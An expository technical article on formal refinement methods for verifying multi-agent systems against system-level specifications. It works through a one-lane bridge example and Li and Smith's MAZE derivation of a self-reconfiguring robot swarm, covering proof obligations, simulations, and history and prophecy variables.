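# Formal refinement methods for verifying multi-agent systems against system-level properties

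## What does it mean for agents to implement a system-level specification?

Refinement is a method for proving that a detailed design does only what a more abstract description of the system allows. This description, called the specification, states what the system must achieve but not how. The designer adds detail in small steps and proves each step correct before taking the next, so the final version, which may be close to running code, still meets the original specification.

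A multi-agent system consists of several agents that affect one another. *Formal development of multi-agent systems using MAZE* (Li and Smith, 2016) defines an agent as a component that can initiate actions without external control, which includes the simple sensors of a self-organising network as well as "intelligent" software. The requirements usually describe the whole system, for example that the robots end up in a given shape or that two vehicles never meet on a narrow road, but developers program the individual agents. Refinement connects the two through a chain of proofs that starts from the system-level specification and ends with rules that each agent can follow.

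### States, actions and a one-lane bridge

The underlying mathematical object is a transition system, which consists of a set of states, a set of initial states and a set of permitted steps between states. Realistic systems have too many steps to list individually, so designers group them into named actions. Each action has a guard, the condition under which it may occur, and an effect on the state. An action is enabled when its guard holds.

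A small example will do for most of what follows. Two carts, A and B, share a bridge with one lane, and they must never be on it together. The specification has a single variable, *on*, which stands for the set of carts currently on the bridge. At the start *on* is empty. There are two kinds of action, one of each for either cart c:

- *enter(c)* has the guard *on* = ∅, and its effect is to make *on* equal to {c}.
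- *leave(c)* has the guard c ∈ *on*, and its effect is to remove c from *on*.

The requirement that *on* has at most one member is an invariant, a condition that holds in every state the system can reach. It holds at the start because *on* is empty. *Enter* preserves it because a cart can enter only when the bridge is empty, and exactly one cart enters. *Leave* preserves it because it only makes the set smaller. We can therefore prove the invariant by checking only the initial state and single steps, without examining whole runs of the system, which can be infinitely long.

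When the bridge is empty, *enter(A)* and *enter(B)* are both enabled, and the specification does not prescribe either. This nondeterminism involves no probabilities. The designer can settle the choice later, or the carts can settle it as they run. Li and Smith use nondeterminism in agent systems to defer specifying how an agent decides what to do. Much of an agent's complexity lies in this decision procedure, and the designer would rather ignore it at an early stage, so the abstract version leaves the choice of action open. Adding the procedure later amounts to strengthening guards, so that some actions occur in fewer situations than before.

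### Refinement as inclusion of traces

A run of the bridge is a sequence of states, such as ∅, {A}, ∅, {B}, ∅. In a more detailed design, the states also contain details that don't matter outside the system, such as a cart's message queue. Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, therefore split the state into an externally visible part and an internal part. In one of their examples, two clocks display hours and minutes but keep the seconds hidden. One clock advances by one second at each step, the other by ten. Between two changes of the display, the one-second clock takes fifty-nine hidden steps and the ten-second clock takes five. The model does not record how long a step lasts, so without the hidden steps the two clocks produce exactly the same sequences of displays, and each correctly implements the other.

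Steps that change nothing visible are stuttering steps. Take a run, keep only the observable part of each state, delete the stuttering, and what remains is an observable trace. A concrete system C refines an abstract system A if every observable trace of C is also an observable trace of A:

tr(C) ⊆ tr(A)

The inclusion is required in one direction only, so C may do less than A allows. It usually does, because design decisions remove nondeterminism. Carts that strictly take turns refine the bridge specification, even though the specification also lets one cart cross three times in a row. Jim Saxe, in a review printed at the front of Abadi and Lamport's report, compares refinement to ordering a circuit. The client asks for a box with circuit S inside and receives an epoxy brick with the right number of wires and a different circuit inside. The client cannot detect the swap without breaking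 the brick open if, for every behaviour of the brick, S has a behaviour with identical external signals.

In practice, the specification and the implementation rarely use the same variables, so someone has to define which concrete states correspond to which abstract ones. In Abadi and Lamport's example, the specification gives a register the initial value −3, and the implementation gives it the bit string 1111100. We can't determine whether one implements the other until someone defines how bit strings represent integers. For the carts, the mapping would define *on* as the set of carts whose own position variable has the value "bridge".

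Li and Smith build this correspondence into their definition. For each trace of the concrete system there must be an abstract trace of the same length, with the states related position by position. They also require that a finite trace match a finite trace and an infinite trace match an infinite one. This requirement matters because a run in their models continues until no action is enabled, so a system that gets stuck produces a finite trace. The abstract bridge never gets stuck (some cart can always enter or leave), so all its traces are infinite. Two carts that park beside the bridge forever therefore do not refine it, although they would under a definition that compared only the beginnings of runs.

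### Safety and liveness

The parked carts satisfy the invariant but fail a different kind of requirement. In 1977, Leslie Lamport distinguished the two kinds as safety, meaning that nothing bad happens, and liveness, meaning that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made the distinction exact. It defines a property as a set of infinite sequences of states, where a run that terminates counts as repeating its final state forever. A program has the property if all its sequences belong to the set.

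P is a safety property if every violation can no longer be undone after some finite point. Formally, if a sequence σ is not in P, then there is some i such that the first i states of σ, followed by any continuation, give a sequence outside P. For example, once two carts are on the bridge at the same time, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that puts it in P. "Cart B eventually crosses" is a liveness property because, however long B has waited, it might still cross, so no finite observation refutes the claim.

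Alpern and Schneider also show that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let S be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L consist of every sequence that is in P or outside S. The intersection of S and L is then P. L is a liveness property because every finite sequence can be continued into a sequence in L. If a finite sequence can be continued into a sequence in P, that sequence is also in L. If it cannot, then S contains no sequence that begins with it, since removing such sequences from S would leave a smaller safety property that still contains P. Every continuation is therefore outside S, and so in L.

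Separating safety from liveness is useful because they need different proofs. Safety proofs use invariance, as with the three observations about the bridge. To prove liveness, the prover uses well-foundedness, finding a quantity that keeps decreasing but cannot decrease forever, so the good thing must eventually happen.

The bridge specification, as it stands, is thin on liveness. It guarantees that crossings go on, but it allows a trace in which A crosses again and again and B never does. A design that starves B in this way is a correct refinement, however much the owner of B might object. Abadi and Lamport handle this by giving a specification two parts, a state machine for the safety requirements and a supplementary property for the liveness requirements. The supplement often takes the form of a fairness condition, which obliges certain actions to occur eventually. The designer has to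 think of it, though. Refinement carries over what the abstract traces have in common and supplies nothing that the specification forgot to ask for. (Some requirements, such as keeping a secret, compare several runs with one another and so are not properties of single traces at all; they need separate treatment.)

### What agents add to the difficulty

Nothing so far depended on the carts being agents, but the variable *on* now causes a problem because it belongs to neither cart. The guard of *enter(A)* is a condition on the global state, and in the abstract system A tests it and drives onto the bridge in one indivisible step. A physical cart has only a sensor, its own memory, and perhaps a radio, so its information about the rest of the system is delayed and incomplete.

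Suppose each cart looks at the bridge and drives on if it is empty. Looking and driving are now two steps, where the specification had one. A looks and finds the bridge empty, and B does the same before A drives on. Then B drives on too. The trace is ∅, {A}, {A, B}, which the abstract system does not allow. Both carts followed their rule, and inspecting either program alone would not reveal the fault, because it comes from how their steps interleave.

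Exchanging messages does not remove the problem, because an agent that acts on a message is acting on what was true when the sender sent it. In Li and Smith's models, agents communicate asynchronously through a buffer. The receiver may be busy when a message arrives, and messages may leave the buffer out of order. The designer therefore has to show that the information is still good enough when the agent acts on it.

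Going directly from the global invariant to the carts' programs would mean settling all of this at once. Li and Smith instead follow Franco Zambonelli and Andrea Omicini, two researchers in agent-oriented software engineering, who argue that engineers should describe a multi-agent system at three levels. The macro level describes the function of the whole system, without covering how its agents operate and interact. The bridge specification above is an example. The meso level describes the interactions meant to produce that function, such as a protocol by which the carts settle whose turn it is. In Li and Smith's version, this level still uses variables of the global state, so no agent has to rely on local knowledge alone yet. The micro level describes a single agent, with its own variables and the messages it can send and receive.

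Refinement relates the three descriptions. If the micro-level system refines the meso-level one, and that in turn refines the macro-level specification, then the agents' programs together refine the macro-level specification, because trace inclusion is transitive. Moving from one level to the next can take several refinement steps. At each step, the designer checks conditions on single actions (simulation obligations) instead of comparing infinite sets of traces directly.

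### Where the method came from

Edsger Dijkstra and Niklaus Wirth developed stepwise refinement as a technique for constructing programs, and Dijkstra also proposed it as a way to prove them correct. If each step visibly preserves correctness, the final program is correct by construction. But real steps are often far from trivial, and intuition is a poor judge of them. Back's doctoral thesis at Helsinki, *On the correctness of refinement steps in program development* (1978), addresses how to prove a step correct. The revised version, *Correctness Preserving Program Refinements* (1980), uses one language for specifications and programs and treats correct refinement as a relation between any two texts in it. The relation is reflexive and transitive, so if each version in a sequence refines its predecessor, the final program refines the initial specification. This work, which grew into the refinement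 calculus, dealt with programs that start, compute a result and stop.

Agents mostly run concurrently, which called for other models. *Decentralization of Process Nets with Centralized Control* (Back and Kurki-Suonio, 1983) introduced action systems, in which guarded actions execute one after another until none is enabled. The Z notation describes states and operations in set theory and logic. Object-Z adds classes, which suit systems made of components, and treats an operation as blocked when its condition fails, whereas Z leaves the outcome undefined. Event-B, the subject of a 2010 book by Jean-Raymond Abrial, organises the whole development of a system around refinement. Li and Smith's notation, MAZE, draws on all of these. It extends Object-Z, takes its notion of refinement from action systems because the existing ones for Object-Z do not let a designer strengthen guards, and models its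 proof rules on those of Event-B. Lamport came to similar ideas from concurrent algorithms. He recounts in *A Science of Concurrent Programs* (2026) that he realised the correctness of an algorithm can be stated as another, more abstract program, and that by about 1990 he could write such a program as a single formula of a temporal logic called TLA. The claim that one program implements another then becomes a logical implication between two formulas, together with a substitution for variables. The specification language TLA+ is the practical form of that theory.

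### Refinement, testing and model checking

Most engineers would instead test the carts by running them many times, on the road or in simulation, and watching for collisions. Testing can examine the real system, whereas a proof covers only a model, but tests may miss some of the orders in which the carts can act. Two carts that take ten steps each can interleave those steps in 184,756 ways, and three carts can do so in about 5.5 trillion. The look-then-drive fault appears only when both carts look before either is on the bridge, which may happen too rarely to show up even in a long trial. Lamport reports learning from the concurrent algorithms he began writing around 1973 that there were too many possible orders of execution for anything but a proof to ensure that an algorithm worked.

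Model checking covers all the orders, within limits. A model checker takes a finished design, usually with finitely many states, explores every state the design can reach, and either confirms the property or returns a run that violates it. This needs little human ingenuity, and the violating run is often more useful to a designer than a failed proof. But the global state combines the local states of all the agents, so twenty agents with ten local states each can have up to 10²⁰ global states. Checking the design with two carts also doesn't, by itself, show whether the property holds with three. The invariance proof for the bridge, by contrast, doesn't depend on there being two carts, so it holds unchanged for two hundred.

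Refinement also moves the proof effort to the design stage. *Proving programs correct through refinement (1978)* argues for this because it can stop a development based on a mistaken decision before anyone has to debug the result, and because proving a design seems to be simpler than proving the final, perhaps optimised, program. However, somebody has to invent the intermediate versions and the relations between them, and it is not obvious where to start with a finished design that has no such history. Refinement can be combined with model checking by using a model checker to check a refinement step on a small instance, with two or three agents. This can find most of the silly errors before anyone attempts the general proof.

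## What must be proved at each refinement step?

To prove trace inclusion without comparing whole runs, designers define a retrieve relation, which links concrete states to the abstract states they represent. They then prove a short list of formulas about initial states and single steps, called proof obligations, which together imply trace inclusion. This method is called forward simulation because it follows a concrete run from its start and matches each step with an abstract one.

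### The obligations

Let x be an abstract state and y a concrete one, and let R(x, y) mean that y represents x. An abstract action has guard G and effect E, where E(x, x′) means that the action can lead from x to x′. The concrete action that implements it has guard H and effect F. Each formula below must hold for all values of its variables.

Initialisation requires every concrete initial state to represent some abstract initial state:

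Init_C(y) ⇒ ∃x. Init_A(x) ∧ R(x, y)

Guard strengthening requires that whenever the concrete action can occur, the abstract action could have occurred too. The concrete guard may be stricter than the abstract one but never looser:

R(x, y) ∧ H(y) ⇒ G(x)

Action simulation compares the effects. Whatever the concrete action does, the abstract action must be able to do something that matches it:

R(x, y) ∧ H(y) ∧ F(y, y′) ⇒ ∃x′. E(x, x′) ∧ R(x′, y′)

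A refinement step often adds actions that have no abstract counterpart, such as sending a message. These actions produce the stuttering steps and must leave the abstract state unchanged, so for them the right-hand side is just R(x, y′).

Feasibility requires that an action whose guard holds can really occur:

R(x, y) ∧ H(y) ⇒ ∃y′. F(y, y′)

Without this condition, a designer could accidentally satisfy action simulation by writing an effect that no next state fulfils. The left-hand side of the simulation formula would then always be false, making the formula true. The termination check would also count the action as enabled, although it could never happen.

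Termination allows the concrete system to stop only where the abstract system may stop. If H₁, …, Hₙ are all the concrete guards and G₁, …, Gₘ all the abstract ones, the formula is:

R(x, y) ∧ ¬(H₁(y) ∨ … ∨ Hₙ(y)) ⇒ ¬(G₁(x) ∨ … ∨ Gₘ(x))

The guards here belong to all the agents together. One agent may be stuck as long as another can still act.

Convergence prevents the new actions from going on forever. The designer picks a variant V, a natural number computed from the state, and proves that every new action decreases it:

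R(x, y) ∧ H(y) ∧ F(y, y′) ⇒ V(y′) < V(y)

Other actions may raise V again, so the system as a whole can run forever. The variant can also be a finite set that loses at least one element at each stuttering step. Li and Smith warn that a variant is hard to construct in many complex cases. The designer must then show directly that, from every state, there is a number of steps after which the stuttering cannot continue. Li and Smith also state a more general rule, which lets the concrete system stutter forever if the abstract system can do so from the related states.

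Event-B and action systems divide this list differently. The Event-B names used below come from *Managing LTL properties in Event-B refinement* (Schneider, Treharne and colleagues, 2014). The rules for MAZE adapt those in *Trace refinement of action systems* (Back and von Wright, 1994).

| Obligation | Event-B | Action systems, as adapted for MAZE |
|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | part of INV_REF | Initialisation |
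| Guard strengthening | GRD_REF | part of Action Simulation |
| Action simulation | INV_REF | Action Simulation |
| Feasibility | FIS_REF | built into the guard |
| Termination | separate obligation, deadlock freedom | Termination |
| Convergence | WFD_REF | Stuttering Convergence |

Most of the differences are minor. In Object-Z, for example, an operation's guard is defined as the condition under which its effect is possible, so feasibility needs no proof. The difference in the termination row matters more. Schneider and colleagues describe a lift that moves between the top and the ground floor, and a refinement that adds opening and closing the doors. The lift cannot move while the doors are open. This is a valid refinement in Event-B even if the lift gets stuck with its doors open, because deadlock freedom is a condition on a single machine and not part of the refinement relation. It would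 fail the termination rule in MAZE.

Event-B also lets a designer postpone the convergence proof. Each event is labelled convergent, ordinary, or anticipated. A convergent event must decrease the variant, while an ordinary event may occur forever. An anticipated event only has to avoid increasing the variant, but a later refinement must make it convergent.

Once the designer has written down the retrieve relation and the variant, a program can generate the formulas and often prove them. *pyeb* (Cataño, 2025) presents a tool that does this for Event-B models written in Python, using the automatic solver Z3 for the proofs. Cataño verified five of the seven Abrial models of sequential algorithms he considered, including binary search and integer square root. He left out array reversal and sorting because the tool lacks some of the set operations they need. All five verified models are small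 (99 to 180 lines of Python) and none involves concurrency, so this is weak evidence about agent systems, where most of the work is finding the right invariants.

### Why the obligations are enough

For any run of the concrete system, with states y₀, y₁, y₂ and so on, the proof constructs an abstract run alongside it. Initialisation gives an abstract initial state x₀ with R(x₀, y₀). Suppose the construction has reached a state xₖ with R(xₖ, yₖ). If the next concrete step implements an abstract action, guard strengthening ensures that the action is enabled in xₖ, and action simulation gives a state xₖ₊₁ with R(xₖ₊₁, yₖ₊₁). If the next step is a stuttering step, setting xₖ₊₁ = xₖ preserves the relation. By induction, every concrete state in the run has a related abstract state. Deleting the stuttering from both runs leaves two traces of the same length, related position by position.

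So far, this shows only that the abstract system can keep up with the concrete one. We also need the abstract run to be complete, because Li and Smith match finite traces with finite traces and infinite ones with infinite ones. There are three cases:

- The concrete run implements abstract actions infinitely often. Then the abstract run is infinite too.
- The concrete run stops. By the termination obligation, no abstract action is enabled in the related state, so the abstract run stops there as well.
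- The concrete run goes on forever but only stutters from some point on. A variant rules this out. Under the more general rule, the abstract system can stutter forever from the related state, so it also has a run with the same finite trace.

Initialisation, guard strengthening and action simulation are therefore enough to rule out forbidden steps. Termination and convergence are also needed to rule out a system that avoids forbidden steps because it eventually stops taking visible ones.

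### The bridge with a token

The specification of the bridge had one variable, *on*, the set of carts on the bridge, and let a cart enter when *on* was empty. The refined design gives each cart its own position, off or on the bridge, and adds a token t that names one of the carts. At the start both carts are off and A holds the token. The actions are:

- *enter(i)* has the guard "t = i and cart i is off", and its effect is to put cart i on the bridge.
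- *leave(i)* has the guard "cart i is on", and its effect is to take cart i off the bridge.
- *pass(i)* has the guard "t = i and cart i is off", and its effect is to give the token to the other cart.

The retrieve relation has two parts. The first defines the abstract variable *on* as {i : cart i is on}. The second is an invariant of the concrete system, namely that a cart on the bridge holds the token.

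For *enter(i)*, guard strengthening requires that *on* = ∅ whenever t = i and cart i is off. If some cart j were on the bridge, then by the invariant j would hold the token, so j = i, which contradicts cart i being off. Action simulation follows because after the step only cart i is on, and it still holds the token. *Leave(i)* removes one cart from both descriptions and cannot break the invariant. *Pass(i)* occurs only when the bridge is empty, by the same argument as for *enter*, so moving the token preserves the invariant and leaves *on* unchanged. Feasibility holds because every effect is a plain assignment.

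The proof would fail without the invariant. In a state where B is on the bridge and A holds the token, A could enter, but no abstract step leads from {B} to {A, B}. Although the system never reaches that state, the obligations cover every state that the relation admits, so the designer has to exclude it explicitly. The invariant leaves four of the eight combinations of two positions and a token. Lynch and Vaandrager (1995), in *Forward and Backward Simulations*, note that practical simulation proofs almost always begin by establishing a collection of invariants, usually in several batches.

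The token also removes the look-then-drive fault. A cart may still need one step to test its guard and another to move. But only A can give away the token while A holds it, so nothing B does can make the test out of date. An empty bridge gave no such protection. (The token is still a shared variable here. Carts that communicate by radio would need a further refinement, in which a message carries it.)

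The cart with the token can enter if it is off and leave if it is on, so some action is always enabled and termination also holds.

Convergence fails, however. *Pass* is a stuttering action, and A and B can pass to each other forever while the bridge stays empty. No variant can exist, because two passes return the system to the same state. The design is not a refinement, because this run has a finite observable trace, consisting only of ∅, while every trace of the specification is infinite.

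One repair is to allow a single pass between crossings. Add a variable p, the number of passes left, with initial value 1. *Pass(i)* now also requires p = 1 and sets p to 0, and *enter(i)* sets p back to 1. The variant is p itself. The system can reach six states:

| State | On the bridge | Token | p | Enabled actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nobody | A | 1 | *enter(A)*, *pass(A)* |
| 2 | nobody | A | 0 | *enter(A)* |
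| 3 | nobody | B | 1 | *enter(B)*, *pass(B)* |
| 4 | nobody | B | 0 | *enter(B)* |
| 5 | A | A | 1 | *leave(A)* |
| 6 | B | B | 1 | *leave(B)* |

Because the repair made the guard of *pass* stricter, we have to check termination again. The last column shows this check. The one-pass design is now a correct refinement. It has exactly the same observable traces as the specification, because before each crossing the cart with the token can either enter or let the other cart go.

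Schneider and colleagues use the same technique in a vending machine example. To prevent a customer from paying and taking refunds forever without buying anything, they allow a refund only when a flag is on. Only dispensing an item switches the flag on, and taking a refund switches it off. The variant is 1 when the flag is on and 0 otherwise, which makes *refund* convergent. *Pay* remains anticipated for two refinement steps. It becomes convergent only in the last step, which introduces stock levels and a variant equal to the number of items in stock minus the credit, or zero if the credit is larger.

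### A choice made early and a choice made late

The obligations are sufficient for trace inclusion but not necessary, so a correct design can fail them. Suppose a barrier in front of the bridge opens once, and then one cart crosses. An observer sees the barrier open and then sees which cart crosses. In the specification, a hidden variable w takes the value A or B when the barrier opens, and only cart w may cross. The concrete design has no such variable, and either cart may cross once the barrier is open.

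Both systems have the same two observable traces, so the design refines the specification, but no forward simulation exists. Just after the barrier opens, the concrete system is in a single state from which either cart can cross, and this state must be related to at least one abstract state. If it is related only to the state with w = A, the specification cannot match a crossing by B, and if it is related only to the state with w = B, the specification cannot match a crossing by A. Relating it to both fails for either crossing, because the obligation applies to every related pair.

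Abadi and Lamport give a longer example of the same kind, in which a system displays ten values in sequence. The specification chooses all ten before displaying the first, whereas the implementation chooses each value as it displays it.

The trouble comes from hidden choices and not from nondeterminism as such. Lynch and Vaandrager show that if the observed actions determine the abstract state, then a forward simulation exists whenever every finite concrete trace is also an abstract trace. The original bridge specification meets this condition, even though either cart may enter, because the observer can see which one does. Someone writing a specification for agents can therefore avoid much of the difficulty by not making decisions in secret that could wait. (This result doesn't cover termination or convergence. In Lynch and Vaandrager's setting the beginning of a run also counts as a trace,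 so carts that never move would pass.)

The remaining cases use backward simulation, which matches steps starting from the end of a run. It has three conditions. Every concrete state must represent at least one abstract state. Every abstract state that a concrete initial state represents must be initial. For every concrete step from y to y′, and every abstract state x′ that y′ represents, there must be an abstract state x that y represents and from which the abstract system can reach x′ with the same observable actions.

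For the barrier, let the open state represent both w = A and w = B. If A then crosses, we work backwards from the abstract state in which A has crossed and pick w = A, and we do the same for B. We no longer have to choose w correctly in advance, because we choose it after we know which one crossed.

The soundness proof for a finite run starts at the last state and works back to an initial one. An infinite run has no last state, so a backward simulation does not guarantee a matching abstract run. For example, a specification may let a cart secretly pick any number n, cross n times and stop, while the concrete cart crosses forever. Every finite beginning of the concrete run matches an abstract run with a large enough n, and a backward simulation exists, but no abstract run goes on forever. Lynch and Vaandrager exclude such cases by requiring that each concrete state represent only finitely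 many abstract states. The possible abstract histories then form a graph with finite branching, and by Kőnig's lemma such a graph contains an infinite path if it contains arbitrarily long finite ones.

### History variables, prophecy variables and completeness

Abadi and Lamport follow a different route to the same result. They use refinement mappings, which are retrieve relations where each concrete state y represents exactly one abstract state f(y). The prover then no longer has to search for a matching abstract state. The mapping must satisfy four conditions:

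- f leaves the externally visible part of the state unchanged.
- f takes initial states to initial states.
- f takes each concrete step either to an abstract step or to no change.
- f takes each complete concrete behaviour to one that satisfies the liveness part of the specification.

Only the last of these proof obligations concerns whole runs. In the bridge example, f maps the positions and the token to the set of carts on the bridge, once the invariant has excluded the impossible states.

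A mapping may fail to exist because the specification keeps a record that the implementation doesn't need. Suppose the specification has a three-bit counter but displays only its lowest bit. A device that alternates between 0 and 1 implements it, but the device's current bit doesn't determine the counter's other two. The prover can fix this by adding a history variable to the implementation to record what has happened so far. The variable must not influence the run, so every step that was possible before must remain possible whatever the variable's value.

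Prophecy variables deal with hidden early choices. The barrier design can be proved correct by adding a variable w that predicts, when the barrier opens, which cart will cross. The mapping to the specification is then obvious. The variable w is used only in the proof and never appears in the carts' software. The rule for adding it is the rule for history variables with time reversed. For every original step and every possible prediction after it, there must be a prediction before it that leads there. Each state must also have only finitely many possible predictions. Abadi and Lamport show why with a counter that may stop at any number or count forever. A prophecy variable that predicts how many steps are left would rule out the run that never stops, which changes the system's behaviour.

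The implementation may also take fewer steps than the specification. In the earlier example of the two clocks with hidden seconds, rounding the seconds down to a multiple of ten maps the one-second clock to the ten-second clock. No mapping works in the other direction, because the ten-second clock takes only five hidden steps per minute while the one-second clock takes fifty-nine. Abadi and Lamport use prophecy variables to insert the missing steps. Lynch and Vaandrager instead let one concrete step match a sequence of abstract steps. This gives the prover more to search through, which is one reason to prefer the restricted relations in *Normed Simulations*, where at most one abstract step matches each concrete step.

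Lynch and Vaandrager prove that the two approaches are equivalent, in that a forward simulation exists exactly when a refinement mapping exists after history information is added, and a backward simulation exists exactly when one exists after prophecy information is added.

Are these techniques enough for every correct refinement? The completeness theorem of Abadi and Lamport, which appeared in a journal in 1991, gives a positive answer under three conditions. If an implementation refines a specification, the prover can always add a history variable and then a prophecy variable so that a refinement mapping exists, provided that:

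- The implementation is machine closed, which means that its liveness part does not exclude any finite behaviour that its state machine allows. Otherwise a designer could write a state machine that allows everything and put all the requirements into the liveness part, leaving nothing for a step-by-step proof to work with.
- The specification has finite invisible nondeterminism. After finitely many visible steps, there are only finitely many possibilities for what has happened internally. The cart that secretly picks any number n violates this.
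- The specification is internally continuous. If it forbids a complete behaviour, one can tell from the visible part together with some finite portion of the whole behaviour. A hidden bit that must be true in exactly those runs that eventually stop violates this condition, because a prophecy variable would have to guess at the start whether the run ever ends.

Every specification of a safety property is internally continuous, and every safety property has some specification with finite invisible nondeterminism. A safety property can therefore always be specified in a way that allows a proof of this kind. Abadi and Lamport did not know whether a similar result held for arbitrary liveness properties.

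Lynch and Vaandrager prove a corresponding theorem for simulations. If every finite trace of the implementation is a trace of the specification, then there is a forward simulation from the implementation to some intermediate system and a backward simulation from that system to the specification. The intermediate system's state is the list of everything observed so far. If the specification has finite invisible nondeterminism, the backward simulation also has the finiteness property, so the proof covers infinite traces as well.

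These theorems are of limited practical help. In Abadi and Lamport's proof, the history variable records the entire run, and the prophecy variable predicts a matching piece of an abstract run. That abstract run is guaranteed to exist only because the theorem assumes that the refinement is correct. The theorems also leave open whether a given specification language can express the added variables. They do show that the lack of a simulation is not a reason to abandon a correct design.

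### An agent's policy as a strengthened guard

The one-pass design still leaves open whether the cart with the token enters or passes. An agent makes this choice using its policy, the rule by which it chooses its next action from what it observes. A programmer may write the rule, or a training procedure may produce it.

Let πᵢ be the policy of cart i, and let oᵢ(y) be what cart i observes in state y. (If the policy uses memory, the memory is part of y.) Adding the policy to the model replaces the guard H(y) of each action α of cart i with

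H(y) ∧ πᵢ(oᵢ(y)) = α

and leaves the effects alone. The new guard implies the old one, so guard strengthening holds whatever the policy is. Action simulation holds because the effects have not changed, and initialisation holds because the initial states have not changed. To this extent, the proof needs no information about how the policy reaches its decisions.

But the formula describes a cart that cannot carry out a forbidden action even if its policy picks one. A real cart simply does what its policy picks. The model is faithful only if, in every reachable state y and for every action α of cart i,

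πᵢ(oᵢ(y)) = α ⇒ H(y)

So the whole system is safe as long as each agent chooses only permitted actions. A cart may choose *enter* only when it is off the bridge and holds the token. This local guard is practical for a single agent because the cart can observe both facts itself, whereas it could not reliably observe that the bridge was empty.

Termination does not follow, because in four of the six states only one action is enabled, and the system stops if a policy does not select it. Suppose B's policy is never to enter with a heavy load, B has one, and A passes the token. The system is now in state 4, where the pass has been used up and only B can act, but B does not enter, so both carts wait forever. No cart has chosen a forbidden action, and no collision can occur, but the specification never stops, so this is not a refinement. To prove termination, the designer must show that in every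 reachable state where the specification can continue, at least one agent's policy selects an enabled action. This depends on the policies in combination, so checking each one for forbidden actions cannot establish it.

A variant that proves convergence for the permitted actions still works under a policy that only declines actions, because such a policy cannot create new stuttering. In the one-pass design, *pass* therefore converges under any policy. The original token design had no variant, so convergence depends on the policies. Two waiting carts will pass the token back and forth forever, using only permitted actions, if each passes whenever the other is waiting, but not if each enters whenever it holds the token. In Event-B, a designer can label *pass* as anticipated and prove convergence once the policies are known.

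Policies also tend to introduce new actions, such as taking another sensor reading or revising a plan. Each is a stuttering action and needs a variant, because a cart that keeps revising its plan without limit never crosses.

A policy that passes every obligation may still not behave as intended. In the one-pass design, cart A has a choice only in state 1 and cart B only in state 3. If each choice is deterministic and depends only on the current state, there are four combinations of policies. All four are correct refinements, but three of them starve a cart, which the specification allows. If A enters in state 1, A keeps crossing and B never does, whatever B's policy is in state 3. If A passes in state 1 and B enters in state 3, B keeps crossing and A never does. The carts take turns only if both pass.

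Some refinement methods would not allow any of these policies. *Refinement and Verification of Real-Time Systems* (Kolano, Furia and colleagues, 2010) describes ASTRAL, a specification language whose rules for sequential refinement require the concrete entry condition to be equivalent to the abstract one, so whenever an abstract action is enabled, its implementation must be enabled too. This avoids deadlocks caused by declined actions, but it also prevents an agent from declining an action that the specification allows. Li and Smith's rules let agents decline such actions, so the designer has to prove termination again when the policies are added, along with convergence for any loop that the design left open or that the policies introduce.

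## How is a robot swarm derived from its goal?

Li and Smith apply MAZE to a swarm of robots that hold on to one another and rearrange themselves into a given shape. The swarm's algorithm originated with the roboticists Kasper Stoy and Radhika Nagpal. *Using cellular automata and gradients to control self-reconfiguration* (Stoy, 2006) describes a version in which the robots are cubes, and each can communicate only with the robots that touch it. A robot moves by rotating around a neighbour or sliding along a layer of other robots.

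The shape grows from one robot, the seed, which starts at a position in the target shape. If a neighbouring position in the shape is empty, the seed sets up a gradient by storing the number 0. Its neighbours store 1, their neighbours store 2, and so on. A spare robot moves towards smaller numbers until it reaches the seed, takes the empty position, and then recruits others in the same way.

Li and Smith change two things. Several robots may recruit at once, so each robot keeps the smallest number it has received, and a recruiter cancels its gradient once its neighbouring positions are full. Stoy also uses a second gradient to stop groups of robots from losing contact with the rest, whereas Li and Smith use the recruitment gradient for this purpose too. Their development has five specifications:

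| Specification | Level | New variables | Main actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | macro | *atoms* | *Configure* |
| System 2 | macro | *placed* | *Place* |
| System 3 | meso | *recruiters* | *Recruit*, *Move* |
| System 4 | meso | *grad* | *CreateGrad*, *Propagate*, *Follow*, *Join*, *DissipateGrad* |
| System 5 | micro | each robot's own variables, a message buffer | *NewGrad*, *SetGrad*, *Request*, *Respond*, *Move* |

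### From one action to one robot at a time

System 1 has a constant *target*, the set of positions in the desired shape, and a variable *atoms*, the set of positions that robots currently occupy. The two sets must have the same size, so there are as many robots as positions to fill. The only action, *Configure*, has the guard *atoms* ≠ *target* and sets *atoms* to *target*. After that, no action is enabled, so the system stops.

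This simple specification defines what every later version must achieve. Every run of System 1 must end, but only once the shape is complete. If System 5 refines System 1, every run of the swarm ends with the robots in the target shape. The specification does not limit how they get there, so the result depends mainly on the termination and convergence obligations.

System 2 adds the set *placed*, the positions of robots that have settled for good. (A robot may happen to be in a target position without being placed, and it can then still move.) *Place* is enabled as long as some target position is missing from *placed*, and it adds one. The other robots may move in any way during the same step. The retrieve relation is:

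target₁ = target₂ ∧ (placed₂ = target₂ ⇒ atoms₁ = atoms₂)

The robots' positions in the two systems need to match only when the shape is complete. Every *Place* except the last is therefore a stuttering step, and the last corresponds to *Configure*. The variant is the number of positions still to fill.

Li and Smith's relation is slightly too weak for this proof, which they call straightforward. While the shape is incomplete in System 2, the relation doesn't restrict atoms₁, so it allows a state of System 1 in which the robots already form the shape. System 2 can then take its last *Place*, but *Configure* is not enabled in System 1, so action simulation fails. Adding the clause "if placed₂ ≠ target₂, then atoms₁ ≠ target₁" repairs the proof. The token design for the bridge needed its invariant for the same reason.

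### Recruiting, and the missing seed

System 3 splits *Place* into two actions. It introduces *nb*, the relation between neighbouring positions, and *recruiters*, the set of placed robots that have called for help:

- *Recruit* lets a placed robot next to an unfilled target position become a recruiter, if it is not one already.
- *Move* fills an unfilled target position next to a recruiter and adds it to *placed*.

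The retrieve relation equates *target*, *atoms* and *placed* in the two systems. *Move* then corresponds to *Place*, and *Recruit* is a stuttering action because it changes only the new variable. The variant is the number of placed robots that have not yet recruited.

The rule that each robot recruits only once came out of a failed proof. In *A Formal Development Approach for Self-Organising Systems*, a shorter treatment from 2014, Li and Smith at first let a placed robot recruit any number of times, so *Recruit* could repeat forever without any robot moving. Allowing only one *Recruit* before each *Move* would have solved this, but it would also have prevented several robots from recruiting at once, which the algorithm needs. They limited each robot to recruiting once instead.

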